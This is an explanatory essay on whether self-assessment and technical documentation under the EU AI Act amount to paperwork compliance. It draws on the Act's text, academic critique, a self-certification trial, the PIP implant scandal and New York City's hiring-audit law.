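# Is compliance with the EU AI Act only paperwork? Self-assessment, technical documentation and the Code of Practice

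## What the AI Act asks providers to document and certify

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages up to August 2028. The Act bans a few practices, but its most detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems. A system is classed as high-risk either because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams, rating credit or sorting job applications, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers under Annex I, such as a medical device. The provider is the company or body that develops the system and markets it under its own name. It must establish that the system meets the Act's requirements before the system goes on sale, but for most Annex III uses nobody outside the provider has to check this first.

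Critics have attacked the arrangement since 2021, when the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius published a detailed critique of the Commission's draft. They worried that a provider could satisfy the law on paper and still sell an unsafe or unfair system. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which documents the Act requires and who reads them.

The method comes from EU product-safety law, which covers products such as toys and lifts. Since the mid-1980s the EU has mostly kept technical detail out of these laws. The legislature sets essential requirements in broad terms, and the manufacturer works out how to meet them, keeps the evidence in a technical file, signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark. It may then sell the product in every member state. To save effort, the manufacturer can follow a harmonised standard, a technical specification that a European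 standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat the requirements it covers as met unless someone shows otherwise. Riskier products require a notified body, an independent and usually private certification firm authorised by a member state. Market surveillance authorities, which can inspect products, withdraw them from the market and impose fines, do most of their work after the sale.

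Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act set out the essential requirements for high-risk systems. They cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The wording is general. For instance, a system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act gives no figure.

### Three routes to the CE mark

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that its system meets these requirements. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* sets out three versions of this procedure.

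Providers of AI systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, assess their own compliance through "internal control". The Act gives them no option to use a notified body instead. They can pay for an outside audit, but the result has no legal effect under the Act.

In biometrics, the remaining area, a provider may assess its own system (face-recognition software, for example) only if it has applied harmonised standards in full, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue as a substitute. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, as it would have to today because most of the standards are late. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

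AI in products covered by Annex I follows the procedure set by the product's own law, with the AI requirements added. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this part of the Act. Where a product law lets manufacturers skip the outside check if they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's essential requirements. Including high-risk AI does not by itself require them to hire a notified body. The amendment also removed machinery from this route and requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation instead.

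The legislators left open whether self-assessment would be enough. Article 43 also lets the Commission move any of the seven self-assessed areas to outside assessment, in whole or in part, without a new law. In doing so, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm to safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take over.

### A CV-screening firm, step by step

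The European Commission's *AI Act* overview names CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. If a company sells employers software that scores and ranks job applicants from their CVs, and does not invoke Article 6(3), an exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, it has to assess its own compliance with the Act.

The company begins with a **quality management system**, a set of written policies and procedures for how it builds and maintains the product. The European Commission's text of *Article 17* lists thirteen things that these must cover. Some are generic, such as record-keeping, but others matter a great deal for a CV screener: which tests staff run before, during and after development, and how often; how the company collects, labels and filters its data; and which managers and employees answer for each item. A small company can do all this on a smaller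 scale, but still with the rigour needed to comply. Nobody outside the company approves the documents, but it must keep them for ten years in case a national authority asks for them.

**Technical documentation.** This is the central document, and the company must finish it before the first sale and keep it up to date. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* sets out nine points:

1. a general description of the system, including its purpose, versions and instructions for use;
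2. how the company built it: design choices, architecture, training data, human oversight measures, testing and cybersecurity;
3. how it performs and how people control it, with its limitations and foreseeable risks;
4. why the chosen performance metrics suit this system;
5. the risk management system;
6. changes over the system's lifetime;
7. the harmonised standards applied or, if there are none, the solutions adopted instead;
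8. a copy of the declaration of conformity;
9. the plan for monitoring after sale.

For the CV screener, most of the work falls under point 2. The company must record what the ranking optimises for (for example, resemblance to past hires or predicted job performance) and the reasoning and assumptions behind its design. It must describe where the training CVs came from and how people labelled them. It must also include metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts" and test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. Under point 3, it must state how accurate the software is for the specific groups on which employers will use it. A file with no comparison between, say, older and younger applicants would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

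Annex IV sets no pass mark, such as a maximum acceptable gap between groups. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds that they set themselves in advance.

Smaller companies can fill in a simplified form, but the Commission has not yet produced it when the law takes effect for them. The 2026 amendment extends this option to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the small-business category. Market surveillance authorities can demand the file, but again no outsider approves it. The Act gives no right to the file to employers who buy the software or to the applicants it ranks.

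Annex VI sets out the self-assessment procedure in four sentences. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the essential requirements. Finally, it verifies that the design and development process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

In the middle check, which matters most, the company examines its own technical documentation. Annex VI does not require anyone to run the software again at this stage. The testing has already happened, and the company chose the tests and wrote up the results. The last check guards against documentation that describes a process nobody followed, but the company performs that check too. Annex VI does not mention a report on the assessment, and the company does not need outside approval of its conclusion.

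A notified body would do more with the same file. According to the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires this. It can order further tests, and must carry out its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model, including its parameters. The assessment is still largely an examination of documents, but the notified body refuses the certificate if the system falls short. It also returns for periodic audits.

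The provider next signs a **declaration of conformity**, which states that the system meets the essential requirements. It keeps the declaration for ten years and gives authorities a copy on request. The declaration is more than a formality because, in the European Commission's text of *Article 47*, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing it up. Nobody countersigns it, so the provider cannot blame a certifier if the file turns out to be wrong.

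Software usually carries a digital CE mark, which users must be able to reach easily through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. The CV screener's mark will have no number, which is about the only sign to a buyer that the company assessed itself.

Before the first sale, the company registers the system in an EU database. *Annex VIII* requires the entry to include the system's name and purpose, a "basic and concise" description of its inputs and operating logic, the countries of sale, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use, but not the technical file. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance on specific groups, so the public can read the results the company reports but not the evidence for them.

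The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database describes an online form that the provider fills in after proving its identity. A company that self-assesses its product therefore has to prove only its identity to an official before selling it.

**Monitoring after sale.** The company must keep collecting and analysing data on how the software performs, following the plan in its technical file. The amended Act requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template for that plan by 2 September 2027; the earlier version would have made the template binding. The company must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, generally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a ranking that systematically marks down women could qualify.

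The authority is the first outsider with real powers to enter the process. It can demand the documentation and the data sets and, under stricter conditions, the source code. If the company, or another firm in its group, had also built the underlying general-purpose model, the supervisor would instead be the AI Office, a department of the Commission. A national equality body can obtain documents through the authority where its mandate requires them. These bodies receive the material only if they request it.

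A later redesign requires a new assessment if it counts as a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the company described in its original file, such as periodic retraining on employers' decisions, do not count as substantial modifications.

### When the duties begin

No provider has yet had to do any of this. The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation came into force six days before that date. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The European Union cited late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The amendment postpones the classification rules, the essential requirements and the duties of providers. Article 43 kept its original date, but it has no practical effect until those parts apply.

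Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the CV company lawfully launches its product in November 2027, it can keep selling it to private employers without a self-assessment as long as it makes no such change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

Providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which others build products, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated by its research service in October 2026). Article 53 requires them to document the model for the AI Office and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose systemic risk, including evaluation, risk mitigation, incident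 reporting and cybersecurity. General-purpose models need no CE mark or conformity assessment, though their providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance.

### What "paperwork compliance" means

Paperwork compliance means meeting a rule's documentation requirements without making the change in conduct or product that the rule's makers wanted. A company can do this in good faith. The CV company might fill in all nine points of Annex IV honestly, with thresholds it thinks reasonable, and sell exactly the software it would have sold anyway. Extensive documentation doesn't prove that a company's compliance is only paperwork, since writing down who tests what can lead it to test things it had neglected.

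The idea has a long history in the sociology of organisations. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them, and then keep those structures separate from daily work, a practice they called "decoupling". Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to American civil rights law, under which employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. She found that these visible signs of obedience, or "symbolic compliance", could satisfy outsiders, eventually including judges, whether or not they changed how the employer treated people.

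Applied to the AI Act, the charge combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is who writes the detailed test that turns "appropriate" accuracy into a number or a method, which may be a standards committee or the provider's own engineers. The second is who checks that the provider has met it. For the CV company, that means its own staff before sale and perhaps an authority afterwards. The third is whether passing the test shows anything about how the system behaves, for example whether two equally qualified applicants with different surnames get the same score. Using a notified body would change who checks, but even a scrupulous outside auditor would still certify a bad product if the test measured the wrong thing.

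## The argument from the legal text

The claim that companies can satisfy the AI Act on paper goes back to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), a close reading of the Commission's first draft. Several of the paper's points form one argument. Private standards bodies write the working rules, with little input from the people whom AI systems affect. Providers check themselves against those rules and keep the evidence in their own files, and the people affected cannot compel an authority to investigate. "Paperwork compliance" is a label for this argument that the paper itself does not use. Paragraph 108 summarises the ideas as "arcane electrical standardisation bodies" writing the real rules and providers "quietly self-assess[ing]" against them.

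The Act's text changed a good deal before its adoption in 2024, and again in 2026, so part of the critique is now out of date. But the adopted Act is weaker than the draft on one point.

### Standards bodies as rule-makers

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (paras 50 to 53) call CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that write European technical standards, "arguably the most important actors" in the draft AI Act, which never mentions them. In theory, a provider can ignore a harmonised standard and work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, but it must then justify its choice and risk an authority disagreeing. A standard usually costs a few hundred euros, and following it brings the presumption of conformity. De Vries, Kanevskaia and de Jager (2023) likewise conclude in *Internal Market 3.0*, a study of EU product law, that most producers prefer standards because they are cheaper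 and legally safer, which makes their "voluntary" status debatable.

The adopted Act barely changes this incentive. Under the draft, providers who chose their own approach to risk management still had to take harmonised standards into account. The final text refers only to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which makes it slightly easier to depart from a standard. This step of the argument therefore holds only once standards exist, and most are late. Until they arrive, the CV company from the previous section has to interpret the law itself and have its own engineers write the test.

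Paragraphs 54 to 57 discuss who takes part in writing standards. Consumer organisations rarely have the staff to follow private technical committees, many affected communities have no EU-level body to represent them, and the European Parliament has no binding veto. According to de Vries and colleagues, consumer groups can sit on the committees but cannot vote on harmonised standards, and large companies tend to set the agenda. Who takes part matters because even an ordinary safety standard involves a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. For a CV screener, a committee might have to decide how large a gap between men's and women's scores to tolerate, which engineering expertise can't settle.

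Defenders of the system reply that standards can protect rights if the right people help to write them. The adopted Act partly provides for this. Article 40 calls for balanced representation, and before requesting a standard the Commission must consult an advisory forum on which the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat. Under Article 41, the Commission can also write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or give too little attention to fundamental rights. Systems that meet these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as systems that meet the standards, and a provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

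The draft Act contained a version of this power, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius gave it little space because the Commission had shown no desire to use it. The 2026 amendment left Article 41 unchanged, and its preamble lists the delay in common specifications as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The reply is therefore right about what standards could do, but the Act doesn't guarantee that they will do it, because rights groups still have no vote and the fallback depends on the Commission choosing to use it.

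The standards system also faces a constitutional objection. The *Meroni* doctrine, which dates from 1958, bars EU institutions from handing broad discretionary powers to outside bodies. The system has coexisted with this rule partly because standards count as voluntary private documents. If courts treat them as law, it becomes harder to deny that private bodies are making law. The Court of Justice moved in that direction in *James Elliott* (2016), when it held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. But it also stressed that the Commission initiates and monitors the work and decides whether to publish the standard's reference, which is probably the best answer to the delegation objection. The Court did not decide whether the delegation itself is lawful, so its legality remains in doubt.

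In March 2024 the Court went further, in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the General Court sided with it in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment and found an overriding public interest in disclosure. Anyone who wants to rebut the presumption of conformity has to read the standard to show that the product fails it or that the standard itself is defective. The Court also accepted that companies may find it difficult or even impossible to use a route other than the standard, which supports the argument about incentives.

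A rejected job applicant's lawyer should therefore be able to get a future AI standard from the Commission without buying it, which largely answers the complaint about price. But getting the standard this way doesn't give anyone a seat on the committee or access to the company's technical file.

### Self-assessment and its defenders

In paragraphs 58 to 63, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found "almost no situations" in which the draft required a notified body for the AI Act to check compliance. The exception was biometrics, and even there a provider could assess itself once harmonised standards existed. The Commission expected the standards to be ready before the rules applied, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested that these notified bodies might never be needed.

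Delays to the standards have postponed that outcome, but the adopted text still allows it. The European Commission's text of Article 43 gives no reason for treating biometrics this way, but its conditions suggest that a company shouldn't assess itself against a test it wrote. A face-recognition company may assess its own system only against a harmonised standard or common specification written by someone else. Without one, a notified body must do the assessment. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses the restricted part. The European Union's 2026 list of the types of system that notified bodies can apply to assess includes remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, but no other Annex III use.

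When there is no standard, the CV company also decides how to meet the requirements and judges whether it has met them, yet the Act leaves it to assess itself. I can find no reason for the difference in the logic of Article 43, so any justification has to come from the general arguments for self-assessment.

The oldest of these defences is that the maker knows the product best. A 2008 EU decision that set the template for product laws states this directly, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note in paragraph 38. They contrast this approach with the one for medicines, which a public authority assesses before sale. The CV company does know which data it discarded and which experiments failed, and an outsider might need weeks to reconstruct that. This is a reason for the company to run the tests and write the file, but not a reason to let it sell the product before anyone else has read the file,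 especially as the company has the most to lose from a bad result. The company's knowledge also has gaps. For example, whether a ranking disadvantages older applicants can depend on who applies to a particular employer.

Recital 125, part of the Act's preamble, offers a better defence. Outside assessment should stay limited "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers' experience is in product safety, where the risks are different. A certificate from a firm that can't evaluate an AI system could be worse than none, because buyers would trust it. This is a good reason to wait, but waiting doesn't create expertise. Paragraph 63 of the critique points out that notified bodies elsewhere explain rules to companies and report back to regulators on how the rules work. If no recruitment or credit-scoring company ever has to hire a certifier, certifiers have little reason to learn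 about such software. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these areas, and the defence gets weaker the longer it doesn't use that power.

### Declaring a listed system not high-risk

In the 2021 draft, every use listed in Annex III was high-risk. The legislators later added a way out. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions:

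- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. This rule should cover the CV ranker, since it uses applicants' personal data to evaluate them. A tool that only spots duplicate applications could qualify for the exemption.

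A provider that decides its system is not high-risk must write down its assessment before the sale, register the system and give the assessment to any authority that asks for it, but nobody has to approve the decision. The adopted Act is weaker than the draft on this point, because a provider that decides wrongly avoids all the later steps, including the technical file and the declaration of conformity.

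The Commission originally proposed that the 2026 amendment abolish the registration, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The legislators kept it but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to give "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption or the countries of sale, both of which were in the earlier list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*. A provider must still name the condition it relies on, so a journalist could learn that a company considers its hiring tool "preparatory" but not why.

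Authorities can demand the full assessment, re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to evade the rules. For some time, however, they lacked agreed guidance on borderline cases. The European Commission's deadline for this guidance was 2 February 2026, but in May it was still consulting on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

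### The closed file

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius sort the required information by who receives it (paragraph 44 and the table after it). Only regulators and assessors see the provenance of the training data, the test logs, the design trade-offs and the details of risk management. The adopted Act keeps this division. For policing, migration and border control, the European Commission's text of Annex VIII exempts providers even from submitting the instructions for use to the database.

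The defenders' strongest reply is that a closed file still gives inspectors and courts something to test. Because the CV company must set its metrics and thresholds in advance, an inspector who receives a complaint two years later can repeat the tests and compare the results. A company that gives an authority false information risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover.

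Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also use the file. The 2024 text let them request it directly, but they must now go through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. Bodies with direct powers under other laws keep them. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether a system breaches fundamental rights law, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test.

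Courts can make more limited use of the technical documentation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, allows judges to order the disclosure of evidence. It also presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements. But the directive compensates for harms such as injury and property damage, so it won't help someone who lost a job because of a biased ranking.

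### Complaints, explanations and inspectors

The file's value depends on somebody asking for it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that, under the draft, authorities would have learned about problems mainly from providers and users (paragraph 97). The draft gave affected people no right to complain or sue (paragraphs 98 and 99). They thought this a serious loss, because complaints had driven important EU cases where regulators were reluctant to challenge powerful technology firms. In a 2021 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski wanted them to say more about these missing rights and asked whether other EU laws might fill the gap.

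This part of the critique is the most outdated. *Article 85*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, now lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they are not a victim. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office act on such complaints too, for the systems it supervises.

The right to complain under Article 85 is fairly weak. The authority must take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures, but the article sets no deadline and doesn't require a decision on each case. Data protection law, by contrast, expressly lets people take an inactive regulator to court. Consumer organisations have gained more, because Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws they can enforce through collective lawsuits. However, job applicants may not count as consumers.

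Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. If an employer rejects an applicant based on a high-risk system's output, the applicant can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86*). The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, the right will probably have limited practical effect, because data protection law already contains a similar one and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. If the provider has declared its system exempt under Article 6(3), the applicant loses this right too, unless someone overturns the classification. The employer must also give the explanation without having the technical file. It might tell a woman that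 the software marked her down for a career gap, but one explanation can't show whether the software marks down women in general.

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 was also missing from the draft. Before using most Annex III systems, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. The same duty applies to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. All of these organisations must notify the authority of the results, and public authorities must also put a summary in the EU database. The assessment adds knowledge of local conditions that a provider may lack. But ordinary private employers are exempt, and nobody has to approve the assessments. The 2026 amendment lets organisations reuse relevant parts of their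 data protection assessments, which avoids duplicate work but may encourage copying.

All these rights depend on authorities having enough staff. The Commission estimated that enforcing the whole Act would take between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff at member-state level (paragraph 102). Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this "dangerously optimistic", and noted that the larger data protection authorities employ hundreds. The adopted Act requires member states to provide adequate resources and report on them, but sets no minimum. It also lowered the maximum fine for breaching the data-quality rules from 6% of worldwide turnover in the draft to 3%.

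The Act prohibits the CV company from selling a ranking that fails the essential requirements, but it lets the company decide for itself that the ranking passes and sell it until an authority finds otherwise. A close reading of the text can't show how often companies will abuse this arrangement, or whether demanding customers, conscientious engineers or fear of lawsuits will lead them to test properly anyway.

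## Evidence from trials, standards work and comparable rules

No company has yet had to certify a high-risk system under the AI Act, so evidence on how self-assessment works in practice is indirect. Some comes from a trial by researchers and the first finished standard. The rest comes from two older regimes, EU certification of medical devices and New York City's law on hiring software.

### A trial on an art installation

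In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the software that classifies viewers' facial expressions from webcam footage in RIOT, a film by the artist Karen Palmer that changes with the viewer's mood. They then took the rebuilt software through a self-certification, fixing faults as they found them.

The team had no harmonised standard to work from, so it used an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which works like a long questionnaire. The catalogue covers fairness, reliability, transparency, human control, security and data protection. The team assessed only fairness and reliability. It had also rated other areas as medium risk but ran out of time to assess them.

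The original software chose between four emotions and was right about 54% of the time, which seemed tolerable. But when the team ran it, its average confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. The old documentation reported only accuracy, so readers could not have learned this from it. The training images also had no record of race, age or gender, so the team could not check fairness. It used another program to label the faces and found that most were white and middle-aged. The team then added a third set of images and trained a much larger network. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum, and average confidence rose to 79%.

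These gains are real but slightly overstated. The team changed both the model and the test images, so the two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. If the confidence and accuracy figures come from the same images, the new model's confidence is also about ten points too high, which is a separate reliability problem.

In the fairness test, the new model was right 46% of the time for people over 70, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The team couldn't find more pictures of older faces, noted that older people were not the installation's main audience and did not fix the gap. It still concluded that demographic gaps were "within acceptable bounds across all tested categories". Autischer and colleagues disclose the problem and say that other uses would require a fix before certification, but the same people built the software, judged what was acceptable and awarded the pass.

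The exercise led to a better product, which counts against the idea that self-assessment is only paperwork, but the model also passed with a large known gap. The researchers could rebuild the whole system because they were studying certification, so the exercise can't show what a company with a launch date would do.

The result would not count as conformity under the Act. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the team did not set up a quality management system, plan monitoring after sale or sign a declaration of conformity. More fundamentally, emotion recognition counts as biometrics, so if the rules applied today, with most standards missing, a company could not lawfully certify this software itself and would need a notified body.

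### Testing a company's procedures or its product

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it issued a new request with a deadline of 31 August, ten weeks away. They missed both deadlines. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only quality management had a harmonised standard by October 2026. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and points to the Code of Practice instead.

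CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) connects the finished standard, EN 18286, mainly with Article 17, so the standard deals with how a company runs its AI development. An auditor using this type of standard checks, for example, whether the company has a policy on bias testing, whether a named person carries it out and whether anyone reviews the results. A company can do all of this and still sell a biased product. To test the product itself, a standard would have to specify what data to run through the software, what to measure and how good the result must be.

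Companies already buy certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, but these cover how an organisation manages AI and don't establish that any particular system works. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the standard's goals and definitions also differ from those of the quality management system in the Act. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, found that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect the people affected by the AI. For example, if a CV screener wrongly rejects good older applicants, the employer may hardly notice as long as enough good younger ones remain.

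EN 18286 was written for the Act, so it should avoid that mismatch, but it still covers procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes it as translating legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". It also mentions that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the drafting and pressed for clear requirements. The CV company can use the standard to show that its quality management is in order, but this creates no presumption that its rankings are accurate or fair.

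The unfinished standards on accuracy, robustness and data quality should come closer to testing products, but how close is uncertain. The European Commission asks for testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" only "where applicable", and it also accepts specifications that describe a process. The standards must also cover very different products. Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024), in *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, give the example of speech recognition that mishears some accents. The same error rate might be tolerable in one setting and dangerous in ambulance dispatch, so a general standard can hardly set one limit for both.

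The standards will more likely specify how to measure and leave providers to choose the limit. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected something similar. It thought standards might name the statistical properties of data worth measuring, while the provider's own risk management would help determine which values are "appropriate". Even that would be an improvement, because if every CV-screening company measured the gap between older and younger applicants in the same way, an inspector could compare the companies and ask the one with the largest gap to explain it.

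### The breast implants that nobody opened

Outside certification, which critics of self-assessment often want, did not expose fraud at the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Around 2000 its managers began filling some of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical kind. They kept the purchases out of the company's books and forged invoices to make the quantities add up. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP at its factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and PIP passed every time.

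Verbruggen and van Leeuwen recount in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that PIP knew about all eight visits in advance. TÜV never physically inspected an implant or audited the business records. The French authorities received information about possible problems in 2009 and uncovered the fraud after criminal investigations began in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

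One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had hers removed and sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the certifier's duties were. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to arrive unannounced, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court agreed that certification is there to protect patients, but left it to national law whether a patient could claim damages from the certifier.

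Without a warning sign, a notified body could therefore meet its duties by checking PIP's quality system and design file, without ever opening an implant. The standards have the same gap between procedure and product, but here the checking was done by an outsider under contract with the company it assessed. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, call audits by such contractors "second-party" audits and warn that the auditor may cater to its client.

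In law, the AI Act closely resembles the medical-device rules that applied to PIP, since both follow the EU's product-safety model. But the comparison mostly applies to the few AI systems that need a notified body, and for those the Act is stricter because it requires the notified body to run its own tests if the provider's fall short. Software is also easier to sample, because identical copies of a program should give the same answers under the same conditions. PIP mixed good and bad implants at random, so finding one good implant didn't show that the next was good.

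PIP was also a deliberate fraud, whereas much of the worry about the AI Act concerns honest companies with weak tests. One scandal doesn't give a failure rate for certifiers either, because the products they reject never reach a court. The case does show that hiring an outside certifier is not enough, and that it matters whether the certifier has to test the product.

### New York's hiring audits

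New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers tools like the CV company's. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group, which is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city law sets no minimum.

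For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The missing documents may not mean that employers broke the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and each employer decides for itself whether it does so. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The sample leans towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and shops or warehouses may behave differently.

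The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but bad results may have stayed private. In interviews for a companion study, auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits and found worse results, with 53% containing at least one ratio below 0.8. More troublingly, they found that an audit can follow the rules and still reveal little. In 83% of the audits, race or sex data were missing for some applicants. If all of those applicants had belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could have fallen below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, but the figure was still 28% if they had the same mix as the other applicants. Some auditors used invented test data, and in at least one case they took the applicants' scores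 from a random number generator, which tends to produce fair-looking results whatever the real tool does.

Enforcement did little to correct this. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited the responsible city department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement system "ineffective" (DLA Piper, 2026). When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three quarters never reached the department. The auditors also reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

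Article 6(3) of the AI Act has the same scope problem as New York's law, but it is milder because a provider that exempts itself must document its reasons and register. The Act also puts the main duties on the developer, which has the data, whereas New York puts them on employers, most of which lease the software. European authorities can demand files without waiting for a complaint. The Act forbids the sale of a system that fails its requirements, while an employer in New York complies by publishing its bias audit results, even if they are bad.

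New York's rules are better than the Act in one respect, because they require independent, public audits, which is how researchers discovered the random scores. Under the Act, the CV company would keep the same test report in its private files until an authority asked for it.

### The complaint that the duties are too heavy

Many critics of the Act have the opposite worry. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects to overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the 2026 amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought time. The legislators conceded part of the complaint in the amendment's preamble, which says that delays had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

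Estimates of that burden differ enormously. The Commission's 2021 proposal put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5 to 9% of the system's value in total. Hernandez and colleagues repeat a range of about €193,000 to €330,000 from a paper by the machine-tool industry. The two estimates probably don't measure the same thing, since the higher range looks like the cost of setting up a quality management system for a whole company. A large firm can spread that cost over dozens of products, but a start-up with one product can't. Both forecasts were made before the standards or the simplified form for small companies existed, so neither is strong evidence of what compliance actually costs.

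Opponents of the delay answered that people need the protection now. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, called the Commission's wider package of amendments a rollback of digital protections. The exemption for systems already on sale strengthens the opponents' case, because a biased CV screener launched shortly before the deadline could stay on the market for years without an assessment. Supporters can fairly respond that without the delay, companies would have had to guess in August 2026 what the missing standards would require, which would have been expensive and wouldn't necessarily have protected anyone.

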